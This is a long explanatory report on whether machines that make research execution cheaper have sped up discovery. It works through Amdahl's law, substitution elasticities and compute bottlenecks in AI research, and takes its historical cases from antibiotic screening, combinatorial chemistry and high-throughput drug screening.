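# Whether cheap automated execution has accelerated scientific discovery

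## What cheap execution means and how a speed-up would show

Research requires both judgment and execution. *Judgment* means choosing questions, candidates and experiments, and interpreting the results. AI researchers often call it research taste. *Execution* means carrying out a research step once somebody has decided on it, such as making a compound, running a test, reading DNA or checking a proof. Machines have made execution hundreds or thousands of times cheaper in several sciences. It is much less clear whether discovery sped up as a result, and people who build AI now have a practical reason to ask.

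Much of AI research is software work, and coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision, have made such work abundant. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put Claude's share of its merged code at 80% in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour by mid-August. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with figures like these, and notes that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

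Both sides use history to predict what comes next, but they draw on different parts of it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) treats mathematics as the preview, pointing to the Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in 88 hours. He argues that AI research suits this kind of grinding work even better than mathematics does, because a laboratory mostly wants to know whether a training recipe works and can do without a theory of why.

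Sceptics cite precedents of their own. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* recalls the excitement between 2017 and 2022 over "AutoML", software that searched automatically for better model designs but never changed its author's job as a researcher. In drug research, Perspectives on Pharma's *Another CombinA(I)torial bubble in pharma?* compares today's AI with combinatorial chemistry, which mass-produces compounds by mixing ingredients in every combination. Companies spent billions on it around 2000. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

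All of these people could be right about their own example, because the examples differ in which part of the research became cheap and in what the remaining parts required.

### Five steps, and a search for an antibiotic

Most research projects pass through five steps, often with a good deal of doubling back. A search for a new antibiotic shows them clearly.

| Step | In the antibiotic search | Kind of work |
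|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Decide which bacteria to attack and through which weakness | Judgment |
| Generate candidates | Collect soil microbes, or synthesise compounds | Execution, once someone has judged where to look |
| Test them | Expose bacteria, or a single bacterial protein, to each compound | Execution, once someone has judged which test to trust |
| Validate the survivors | Improve the compound, check that it is safe, try it in patients | A mixture, with a great deal of slow execution |
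| Explain and absorb the result | Work out how the drug kills, learn when to prescribe it, build on it | Mostly judgment |

A *candidate* is anything that a search proposes and then tests. In an antibiotic search the candidates are compounds, and in other searches they may be gene variants, proofs or training methods. *Throughput* is the number of candidates tested per unit of time or money. A *proxy* is a cheap measurement that stands in for the result researchers care about. Nobody can give 100,000 unknown chemicals to patients with pneumonia, so every antibiotic search relies on proxies until very late.

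GlaxoSmithKline ran such a search from 1995. Biologists had just sequenced the first complete bacterial genome, which let drug hunters search a whole genome for proteins to attack. *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007), the company's own account, says the sequencing "heralded a new era of hope". *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases* reports that over seven years the company examined more than 300 bacterial genes and showed that 160 of them were essential to the microbe. The company tested 70 of those against its compound collection in high-throughput screens, in which robots test a whole library of chemicals against one target. Sixteen screens gave hits, which are compounds that pass the first test, and five gave leads, which are compounds good enough for chemists to start improving.

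The robots worked, but people seem to have chosen the wrong compounds to test and the wrong thing to measure. *Antibacterial Discovery*, a review of the field, calls it a "fatal assumption" that the chemical libraries held anything resembling an antibiotic, because antibiotics tend to be larger and far more complex than the molecules chemists usually make. The screens also mostly measured whether a compound acted on an isolated enzyme. A compound can do that very well and still never get inside a living bacterium, which is the difficulty that Lewis (2013) singles out in *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*.

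So a single step can involve both execution and judgment, and automating the execution multiplies the effect of whatever judgment went in. Machines can also do the judgment. An OECD chapter describes "robot scientists" that form a hypothesis, devise an experiment, run it with laboratory robots, interpret the outcome, revise the odds on each hypothesis and begin again. Most of that work is judgment. AI laboratories, however, have so far used agents mainly for execution. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, whose six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) map fairly well onto the steps above. Use grew in every category during 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

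### Three outcomes

When a step becomes cheap, the record afterwards can show faster discovery, more output without faster discovery, or a shift in the bottleneck (the step that limits the speed of the whole process). Antibiotics provide an example of each.

Antibiotic discovery sped up in the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers took bacteria from soil, mostly from a group called actinomycetes, and tested whether anything these bacteria made would stop others from growing. As *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* explains, the test recorded only growth or no growth, and scientists often learned how a drug worked many years after its approval. Even so, according to Lewis, nearly all the antibiotics in use today date from the 1940s to the 1960s or derive from compounds of that period.

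The genome-based screens of the 1990s increased output without speeding up discovery. Companies tested far more compounds, but Karen Shaw said at a National Academies workshop that genomics "has not revealed new targets that gave us new drugs".

High-throughput screening cut the initial phase of drug discovery from several years to several months, according to Olsen in *A Short History of Laboratory Robotics*. The bottleneck moved to the chemistry that follows a successful screen, when chemists make variants of the hit, test them and make more. *On drug discovery against infectious diseases and academic medicinal chemistry contributions* describes this work as handcraft in which a handful of variants can take months when the chemistry is difficult, and a project may need thousands, with no guarantee of success.

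When an automated step produces more but finished discoveries lag, either the bottleneck has moved or the step is only adding output. If the bottleneck has moved, good candidates pile up in front of the slow step, and speeding up that step will release them. If the automated step is producing the wrong candidates, or a poor proxy is picking the wrong ones, faster chemistry downstream would have little to work on. GlaxoSmithKline's five leads from 70 screens look much more like the second case, because its chemists were short of leads.

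### What counts as a discovery

The verdict on a cheap tool also depends on what one counts, and there are at least four reasonable choices.

The simplest measure is a raw count of discoveries. *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, a review of deep learning in the field, draws on a database of 3,453 antibiotic molecules and finds that regulators have approved only 5% to 7% of the candidates discovered since the 1920s. That is around 200 drugs, most of them modified versions of earlier ones, made to get around resistance. Depending on what counts as a discovery, a historian could accurately report thousands, around 200, or the much smaller number of original drug families.

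Discoveries per year come closest to what "speeding up" means in ordinary speech, but a field can raise that number by spending more. If a field finds five drugs a year, and later finds five a year on ten times the budget, its pace is unchanged but its yield per dollar has fallen by 90%. Drug research as a whole roughly followed this pattern from 1950 to 2010, when the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted research dollar halved about every nine years, a trend critics call Eroom's law. The yearly figure matters to a patient waiting for treatment, but judging whether a tool made research more efficient also requires the figure per dollar.

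Importance is the hardest aspect of discovery to measure. A count of new drugs gives equal weight to penicillin and the latest variant of an existing drug. Scholars use citations, prizes or expert opinion instead, but all of these are subject to fashion.

Much of the public argument mixes up these measures. In an essay on AI and scientific productivity, Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri complain that the debate switches between different meanings of both "science" and "productivity". They cite a survey of experts in which only 15% thought research productivity had declined over the previous decade and more than half thought it had risen. Some of those experts may disagree about the facts, but many probably had different meanings in mind.

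### The missing comparison

Even if everyone agreed on a measure, nobody could observe the same field over the same years without the cheap tool. Researchers have to compare the field before and after the tool arrived, and many other things change between those periods.

The problems get harder as discoveries accumulate. Soil screening for antibiotics ran into what *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics with chemical biology for renewed antibacterial drug discovery* calls the coupon collector problem, in which someone who draws repeatedly from the same pool finds new things quickly at first and then mostly repeats. By 1958 companies were already investing in methods to weed out rediscoveries early. The review estimates that finding one new natural antibiotic now requires screening around ten million new bacterial species.

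The arithmetic shows how badly this can mislead. Imagine a soil that holds *N* antibiotics, all equally common, where each test turns up one of them at random. If researchers already know *k* of them, the chance that the next test reveals a new one is (*N* − *k*)/*N*, and they will need *N*/(*N* − *k*) tests on average to find it. With *N* = 100, the first ten antibiotics take about 10 tests in total. The last ten take about 293, or 28 times as many. Now let a machine arrive just before those last ten and make each test ten times cheaper. Each discovery will still cost nearly three times what it did at the start. Someone looking at the graph would see a field in decline and might well call the machine a disappointment, although without it the last ten would have cost ten times more again. (Real soils are worse, since some antibiotics are far rarer than others.)

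The number of people and the amount of money devoted to research also change, often because of the new tool. *Drugs for bad bugs* reports that GlaxoSmithKline was one of several companies that returned to antibacterial research after the first bacterial genome was sequenced. If discoveries had then increased, both the new methods and the extra people and money would have contributed, and a simple count could not have separated their effects. Over the same decades, regulators also began to require more evidence before approving a drug. AI laboratories face a similar problem. OpenAI reports that experiments per researcher rose through 2026 as agents spread, but acknowledges that its computing power was also growing.

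Results from using the same tool on different problems at about the same time can sometimes partly substitute for the missing comparison. In his slides on antibiotic research, Vallance (2014) compared success rates per antibacterial screen of 7% at GlaxoSmithKline and 6.5% at Pfizer with an industry average of 80% across all kinds of disease. Large drug companies used broadly similar screening methods in all these areas, so a gap that wide is hard to attribute to the automation. It suggests that the success of cheap testing depends heavily on what one is testing for. The comparison covers only leads, though, and a field with many leads can still produce few medicines.

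### Delay, and earlier waves of automation

A new tool also takes time to show results, and the delay varies enormously. A proof is complete when someone has checked it, but an antibiotic lead found in 1998 would still have faced years of chemistry, safety work and trials. The drugs approved in 1998 therefore reflected the tools of a much earlier period. In their first few years, the genome-based screens could be judged on little besides throughput. Delay was a reasonable explanation for the lack of results at first, but it was much less convincing by 2013, when Lewis described the high-tech platforms of the 1990s as failures.

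Publication adds further delay. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that peer-review revisions can take years and that finding willing reviewers now takes months.

Tools spread slowly as well. In 1957 Leonard Skeggs introduced a machine that analysed a continuous flow of samples, which helped hospital laboratories that were struggling to meet demand for tests. Two decades later, *Developments in the philosophy of automatic analysis* (Stockwell, 1978) still called automation for industrial applications "embryonic". Industrial samples vary more than blood and urine do from one patient to the next.

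Scientists have been automating bench work since at least 1875, when the American chemical literature described a device that washed filtrates unattended, according to *The first 110 years of laboratory automation* (2012). Chemists mostly expected the machines to relieve them of this work. In the 1950s Magnus Pyke predicted that "skill and dexterity in the laboratory arts will be less in demand" (quoted by Stanley in *Automation in analytical chemistry*). When laboratory robots became fashionable, an *Editorial* (1983) in the *Journal of Automatic Chemistry* complained that many groups were following the trend to get publications, and advised them to work out first what problem they were solving. Adoption of the first generation of robots was limited, which *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* attributes to high costs and an inability to cope with changing procedures.

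F. L. Mitchell, whose reflections on 33 years in the business appeared with an introduction by Stockwell (1984) in *Editorials*, saw two benefits in automation. Machines removed drudgery, cut costs and sped up what people already did by hand. They also made possible measurements that nobody could have done by hand, such as spectra averaged over hours or days, and Mitchell suspected that this mattered more. Accounts may describe both a cheaper version of an old test and an entirely new test as "automation", but there is little reason to expect both to have the same effect on discovery.

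Automation did not remove all the drudgery. Flanagan and colleagues describe synthetic biology laboratories where robots took over repetitive jobs such as pipetting, but researchers, usually junior ones, now prepare and supervise the robots and check and standardise the resulting data.

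## How much a cheaper step speeds up the whole

When one step of a project gets faster, the other steps still take as long as before. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine, and the same arithmetic applies to research.

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 80 go on execution and 20 on judgment. A tool that makes execution ten times faster cuts the 80 weeks to 8. The project now takes 28 weeks, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. More generally, if a share *s* of the time goes to one step, and that step becomes *k* times faster, the project takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of its old time. The speed-up is therefore

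1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

As *k* grows, *s*/*k* shrinks towards nothing and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of time in the step (*s*) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

Making a step ten times faster saves 90% of the time it took, so speeding it up further can save at most the remaining 10%. A tool can make a whole project ten times faster only if the step it takes over used at least 90% of the project's time.

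Amdahl's law assumes that people carry on with the same project in the same way, which researchers rarely do. If testing a compound costs almost nothing, a chemist may test ten thousand instead of agonising over the best ten. That replaces some judgment with execution, and the law has no term for it. (It has no term for predictive validity either, meaning how well the cheap test picks winners.)

### When one input can replace another

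Economists allow for such replacement with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Call execution labour *E* and the scarce input *S*, which could be judgment, laboratory space or computing power. The constant-elasticity version is

*Y* = [*aE*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*S*^*r*]^(1/*r*), with *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is output and *a* is the weight on execution labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarce input caps total output. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, *E*^*a* × *S*^(1 − *a*).

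If both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, the effect of multiplying execution labour by 100 depends on σ. With σ = 0.5, *r* is −1, so the bracket is half of 1/100 plus half of 1, or 0.505. Output is the inverse of that, 1.98, so it roughly doubles. With σ = 1, output rises tenfold, the square root of 100. With σ = 2, the bracket is half of 10 plus half of 1, or 5.5, and output is the square of that, about 30.

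| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 250,500 | No ceiling |

The row for σ = 0.5 matches Amdahl's law with half the time in the faster step. The rows for σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 are fairly close when labour is multiplied by 100, but differ by a factor of about 40 when it is multiplied by a million, so the effect of a modest change in labour is a poor guide to the effect of an enormous one.

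### Weak links

Several economists think that σ is well below 1 for most research, and they call the scarce inputs "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

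Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory using the same idea. The laboratory has a fixed budget and gives each research task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The tasks combine with σ below 1, and Jones mostly uses 0.5. He assumes that a third of the budget goes to machines, broadly in line with American statistics. If those machines became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast.

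Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.5 for a one-third share. Jones gets 2.25 because infinitely good machines cost nothing to use, so the laboratory can spend the third of its budget that paid for them on hiring more people. That raises the remaining human work by another factor of 1.5 (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). If AI improved only half of the machine tasks, leaving the microscopes and particle accelerators as they were, the gain would fall to 1.44.

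Extending machines to new tasks speeds up research far more than improving them at the tasks they already do. If machines were infinitely good and also took over a quarter of what people now do, research would go 4 times faster. If they took over 90%, it would go 225 times faster. For research to go 10 times faster, machines would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however good they are at their current ones.

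The value of 0.5 is for the median field and comes from earlier work by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They inferred it from differences among the people on research teams. Applying it to automation assumes that machines and people combine in the same way as strong and weak colleagues, which is an open question.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the weak-link model to the whole economy. It assumes that every task is essential and sets σ at 0.3. If tasks accounting for a share *s* of spending become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.5, this is Amdahl's limit. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less at 0.3. If cognitive work worth a third of the economy became infinitely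 productive, output would rise by less than 20% at σ = 0.3.

Their evidence for a low σ includes spending on computers. When an input that can easily replace others gets cheaper, people usually buy so much more of it that its share of spending rises. Computing power became much cheaper, yet the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth after 1950 would have disappeared if businesses had stopped automating new tasks that year while existing machines kept improving at their historical pace. They used ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated and when. They describe the measurement as "heroic", which seems fair. Still, the result agrees with Benjamin Jones's calculation that spreading machines to more steps matters more than perfecting them at a few.

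Weak links can delay an acceleration without preventing it. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, AI continues the historical pattern and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income in that model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. These figures are preliminary. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), quotes 13% by 2040 for the fastest scenario and considers even that far too slow, expecting automation to arrive earlier.

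In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide the research process into generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. Each stage can involve searching an enormous number of combinations, and AI helps by predicting which ones deserve a closer look. In their model, scientific productivity is the product of the four stages' productivities, α × β × γ × δ.

A slow stage holds back the total less when the productivities of the stages multiply than it does in a weak-link model. If AI makes design ten times more productive and nothing else changes, science becomes ten times more productive, and further gains in design would keep raising the total. But if overloaded laboratories became ten times less productive at testing, the gain would vanish. Agrawal and his co-authors think that slow stages such as experiments and clinical trials may hold back the total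 for a long time, but consider it too early to tell. They also assume that human judgment will remain indispensable in parts of science for about ten years, so their model is not evidence that it will.

### Does computing power limit AI research?

Apart from judgment, the input most likely to be scarce in AI research is computing power, or "compute". Agents can write the code for an experiment, but running it still requires chips. If a laboratory had unlimited research labour but no additional chips, would its progress reach a limit?

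Epoch AI thought that compute would limit how much AI research could speed up, in a post quoted in Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). It knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI research, so it used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the two inputs have equal weights, that value caps progress at about six times its present pace.

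Davidson thinks the cap is much higher, partly because he doubts that existing estimates of σ apply. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while the forecast applies them to changes of several powers of ten. Most also cover short periods, and over longer ones firms find new ways to use a plentiful input, which moves σ closer to 1. Jones and Tonetti find something similar in their model, where labour and capital replace each other more easily once firms can automate new tasks. The estimates also count workers without allowing for them to become smarter or think faster, as AI systems might.

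His argument about AI itself seems stronger. Laboratories need experiments, and compute is only the resource used to run them. If better algorithms halve the compute that a model requires, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so progress in software would increase the input that was supposed to be fixed.

A sceptic can reply that a laboratory learns much only from experiments close in size to the largest models, and that these experiments grow along with the models. Davidson answers that for ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Near-frontier experiments have therefore become scarcer, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that the supply of such experiments was not the main constraint over the past decade. It is weaker evidence about the future, since an input that was adequate for a few thousand researchers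 could become very scarce once agents do the work of millions.

Davidson also considers a ceiling below ten times implausible, because a laboratory with abundant labour could design better experiments, stop the bad ones early and optimise all its software. This is an intuition, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. His best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, a range in which compute would barely matter early on but could matter a great deal later. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year.

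### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what AI laboratories bought. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and the rental price of chips. If the laboratories kept their costs down, σ is the percentage rise in compute per researcher when compute gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers.

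In the version that counts raw compute, σ was 2.58, so labour easily replaces compute and a shortage of chips need not stop an acceleration. The other version counts near-frontier experiments, which Whitfill and Wu define as research compute divided by the compute used to train the firm's models, and σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

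Both answers come from the same purchases, but one prices compute by the unit and the other by the frontier-sized experiment. A unit of compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories bought so much more of it that the staff's share of spending fell, as happens when one input easily replaces another. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that a single frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. By that measure, the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on the input whose price was rising, as buyers do when they cannot manage without it.

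The choice between the versions therefore depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, which Davidson and the sceptics dispute. The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm and year. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, although Davidson believes it fell. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption could make their frontier estimate badly wrong.

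Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio matters only if the ratio has changed over time, and nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it has.

The raw-compute estimate has problems too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but when σ is below 1, compute does impose a ceiling.

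Even at σ = 1, extra labour raises research effort by less than the table above suggests, because the table gives labour and compute equal weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts the weight on compute at about two-thirds. A hundred times the labour would then multiply research effort by the cube root of 100, or 4.6, instead of 10.

Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings are inconclusive, according to a paper they co-wrote with Cunningham and colleagues. The group tries to avoid the problem by estimating how much each one-point rise in Epoch's index of AI capabilities adds to research productivity. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they get roughly 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Progress would need about 15% per point to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the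 9% figure has been rising.

A laboratory could measure σ properly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Doubling is probably too small a change for this to work well. With equal weights in the formula, twice the researchers would raise output by 33% at σ = 0.5, 41% at σ = 1 and 46% at σ = 2, and few managers can guess that precisely. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the answers much better, because output would be 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times as high at the same values of σ.

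## Making and testing molecules in bulk: combinatorial chemistry and high-throughput screening

During the 1990s, drug companies sped up two steps of their research by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Combinatorial chemistry sped up making compounds, and high-throughput screening sped up the first tests on them.

### 8,000 compounds from 60 reactions

A chemist working in the traditional way makes and purifies one compound at a time. *The rise, fall and revival of combinatorial chemistry* (Nachrichten aus der Chemie, 2022) puts the usual output at 40 to 50 new compounds a year. Drug Discovery Online (1999) gives a range of 25 to 100, depending on how complicated the molecules are.

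In 1982, Árpád Furka, a chemist in Budapest, described a way around this limit: split-and-pool synthesis, which grows molecules on tiny polymer beads. The chemist splits the beads into equal portions, attaches a different building block to each portion, pools the portions and mixes them well, then repeats the process (Furka, 2021, *Combinatorial technology revitalized by DNA‐encoding*).

A chemist might use 20 building blocks, such as the amino acids that make up proteins, and run three rounds. In the first round, the chemist divides the beads among 20 vessels and attaches a different amino acid in each, so the pooled beads carry 20 different compounds. The chemist then mixes the beads and divides them again, so every vessel holds beads of all 20 kinds, and attaching a second amino acid gives 20 × 20 = 400 compounds. The third round gives 8,000. The three rounds take 60 reactions, 20 per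 round, whereas making the same compounds one at a time would take 24,000, three for each compound. Two more rounds would add only 40 reactions and bring the collection, which chemists call a library, to 3.2 million compounds.

Each bead passes through one vessel per round, so all the molecules on it are the same, and a library cannot contain more compounds than there are beads. Because the mixing is random, the chemist needs many more beads than possible compounds. With 8,000 beads for 8,000 possible compounds, about 37% of the compounds would be missing by chance. With 24,000 beads, about 5% would be missing.

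When a mixture of 8,000 compounds kills bacteria, the chemist still has to find out which compound did it. One method is to work backwards through the synthesis. The chemist leaves the 20 portions from the last round unmixed and tests each one to find the best third building block. The chemist then attaches that block to samples saved from the second round, tests them to find the best second block, and repeats the process to find the first. This takes 60 tests instead of 8,000. But drug companies often found that a mixture looked active because many of its compounds each had a weak effect, and then the search found no strongly active compound.

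Many of them switched to parallel synthesis, in which robots run separate reactions side by side and each vessel yields one compound. Nachrichten aus der Chemie reports that this approach was dominant by 2000. It was much less efficient than the original split-and-pool method. Furka estimates that parallel synthesis yields around a hundred compounds per reaction step, while split-and-pool yields millions.

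### The promise of the 1990s

Down To Earth's *Taking a short cut*, written before the field had produced its first major drug, reported that a traditional chemist made about 50 compounds a year at $5,000 to $7,000 each. Pharmacopeia, an American company that specialised in compound libraries, offered 100,000 a year per chemist at no more than a few dollars each. Both work out to roughly $300,000 per chemist per year, so Pharmacopeia was offering 2,000 times as many compounds for about the same money. Thibault Géoui, an industry veteran interviewed in Drug Target Review's *Beyond the hype*, gives a smaller increase of 800-fold.

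The offer came when spending on drug research was rising while approvals fell, and when geneticists expected the human genome to reveal 1,000 to 3,000 new proteins for drugs to act on. Lowe, a chemist who writes about the industry, recalls that sellers of compound libraries also made companies afraid of being left behind.

Each technology also strengthened the case for buying the other. An abstract in *Abstracts of papers presented at the ISLAR*, from a 1996 symposium on laboratory automation, said that testing compounds had replaced making them as the slow step. In 1999, Drug Discovery Online described the opposite problem. A single screening machine could test 100,000 samples a day, far more than chemists using traditional methods could supply. At 50 compounds a year each, 2,000 chemists would need a year to make enough for one machine to test in a day.

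According to *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery*, many large drug companies closed their natural-product programmes in the 1990s and early 2000s, and often disbanded or sold their collections of extracts. They did so because the extracts kept yielding known compounds and the new ones were hard to make in quantity. The closures make combinatorial chemistry harder to judge, because any later fall in the number of new drugs could be due to the failure of the new method or the loss of the older one.

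### Two drugs, or perhaps three

Newman and Cragg (2020), in *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades*, traced the origins of 1,881 drugs approved anywhere in the world between January 1981 and September 2019. They found two that chemists had discovered in a combinatorial library, rather than used a library to improve. These were sorafenib, a cancer drug approved in 2005, and ataluren, which European regulators approved in 2014. They consider one of the two a little speculative. In places they add a third, the cancer drug vemurafenib, which chemists assembled from small molecular fragments in what could be considered a variation on the method. Even three would be about 0.2% of the small molecules on the list, which exclude vaccines and large biological molecules such as antibodies.

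| Origin | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Natural product, unchanged (including herbal mixtures) | 85 | 5% |
| Natural product that chemists modified | 356 | 19% |
| Synthetic, with its active part taken from a natural product | 272 | 14% |
| Synthetic, but mimics a natural substance | 217 | 12% |
| Wholly synthetic | 463 | 25% |
| Proteins and other large biological molecules | 346 | 18% |
| Vaccines | 142 | 8% |

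Newman and Cragg are enthusiasts for natural products, and they define their third category generously. It includes most drugs that block kinases, a family of enzymes often involved in cancer, because these drugs compete with ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Counting only the first two rows still leaves 441 drugs, although many of them come from research that began before combinatorial chemistry existed.

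The tiny number for combinatorial chemistry also needs care, because the table lists a drug under the origin of its skeleton even if combinatorial chemistry later improved it. Newman and Cragg call the method "without par" for improving a molecule once somebody has found an active skeleton. Their count is strong evidence that the big libraries were a poor place to find starting points, but we can learn little from it about how much time the same machines saved in later chemistry.

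Nachrichten aus der Chemie describes serious flaws in the early libraries. Chemists produced enormous numbers of molecules, but only the kinds that machines could make. Most suppliers relied on the same easy reactions, so their libraries resembled one another and covered little new ground. The molecules tended to be flat and greasy, and many could not cross a cell membrane. Natural antibiotics can take a chemist more than 20 steps to build, far too many for early automation.

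Making more molecules could not have solved this problem. Estimates of the number of possible drug-like molecules run as high as 10^30. At that figure, a library of a million molecules covers one part in 10^24, and a library of a billion covers one part in 10^21. The outcome therefore depends on whether the chemist samples a promising region, and choosing that region is a matter of judgment as this report uses the term.

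Publications on combinatorial chemistry peaked in 2002 and 2003. The term then became taboo, and practitioners renamed the technique "high-throughput synthesis". Chemists replaced the huge libraries with collections of roughly 100 to 3,000 compounds designed to share structural features with natural products. Newman and Cragg cite a collection of 96 compounds that yielded a potent and selective blocker of its target enzymes.

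Chemists also began to filter designs by computer before making them. The best-known filter, Lipinski's rule of five, limits the size, greasiness and number of hydrogen-bonding groups of oral drugs. It would have removed many of the useless early compounds, but also 26 drugs that reached the market between 1981 and 2011. Newman and Cragg cite these drugs, all based on natural products, as a warning. A filter is another proxy, and its mistakes multiply when a company applies it to millions of designs.

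### From assay to hit to lead

High-throughput screening starts with an assay, a test that turns a biological effect into something a machine can read. To find a compound that blocks an enzyme, biologists might choose a chemical that glows when the enzyme cuts it. Robots place a different compound in each small well of a plastic plate, add the enzyme and the chemical, and measure the light. A dark well suggests the compound blocked the enzyme.

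Screeners first check that the assay can tell a clear yes from a clear no. They put a known blocker in some wells and nothing in others, then calculate

Z′ = 1 − 3(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / |*m*₁ − *m*₂|

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average signals of the two groups and *s*₁ and *s*₂ their standard deviations. If the empty wells average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the blocked wells average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, Z′ is 1 − 27/90, or 0.7. Screeners usually want at least 0.5. A high score means that the robot reads the enzyme's activity reliably. Whether blocking that enzyme would do a patient any good is a separate matter, and Z′ has no bearing on it.

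Screeners choose how strong a signal counts as a hit, and even a good assay produces many false hits. If 500 of a million compounds truly block the enzyme, an assay that catches all 500 but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will report about 5,500 hits, of which only one in eleven is real. Repeating the test removes random errors but not compounds that interfere with the assay itself, for instance by glowing, because they do so every time. Newman and Cragg regard many published hits as worthless for reasons like this, and point to a review that treats curcumin, from turmeric, as a prominent false lead.

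Chemists test the surviving hits at several doses, make similar molecules, and check that the effect comes from the intended target. Hits that pass these checks become leads, which are still far from being medicines. In *Principles of early drug discovery*, Hughes, Rees and colleagues (2011) estimate that developing a drug, from idea to launch, takes 12 to 15 years and costs more than $1 billion.

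### A thousand times more tests

The multiwell plate is older than the robots, and Noah (2010) credits Gyula Takatsy with inventing it in 1951. The standard version has 96 wells. Later ones fit 384 or 1,536 into the same area, so each test needs far less protein and compound.

Before automated screening, companies kept their compounds as dry powders and staff weighed them out by hand. *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery* puts the rate then at about 20,000 compounds a year. Much of Pfizer's early progress came from dissolving its whole collection in advance. *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* (2007), an account of the company's laboratory in Groton, Connecticut, describes how the laboratory adapted a system for natural products in 1986. The laboratory began with 800 compounds a week and reached 7,200 by 1989. Pfizer's site in Nagoya had increased its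 screening of natural products from 200 samples a week to 10,000, according to slides by the MacMillan Group at Princeton.

By 1999 a single machine could manage 100,000 a day, and *From Ocean to Medicine* gives a later range of 100,000 to a million. Assuming 250 working days a year, going from 20,000 a year to 100,000 a day is about a 1,250-fold increase, which fits the thousandfold gain Géoui describes.

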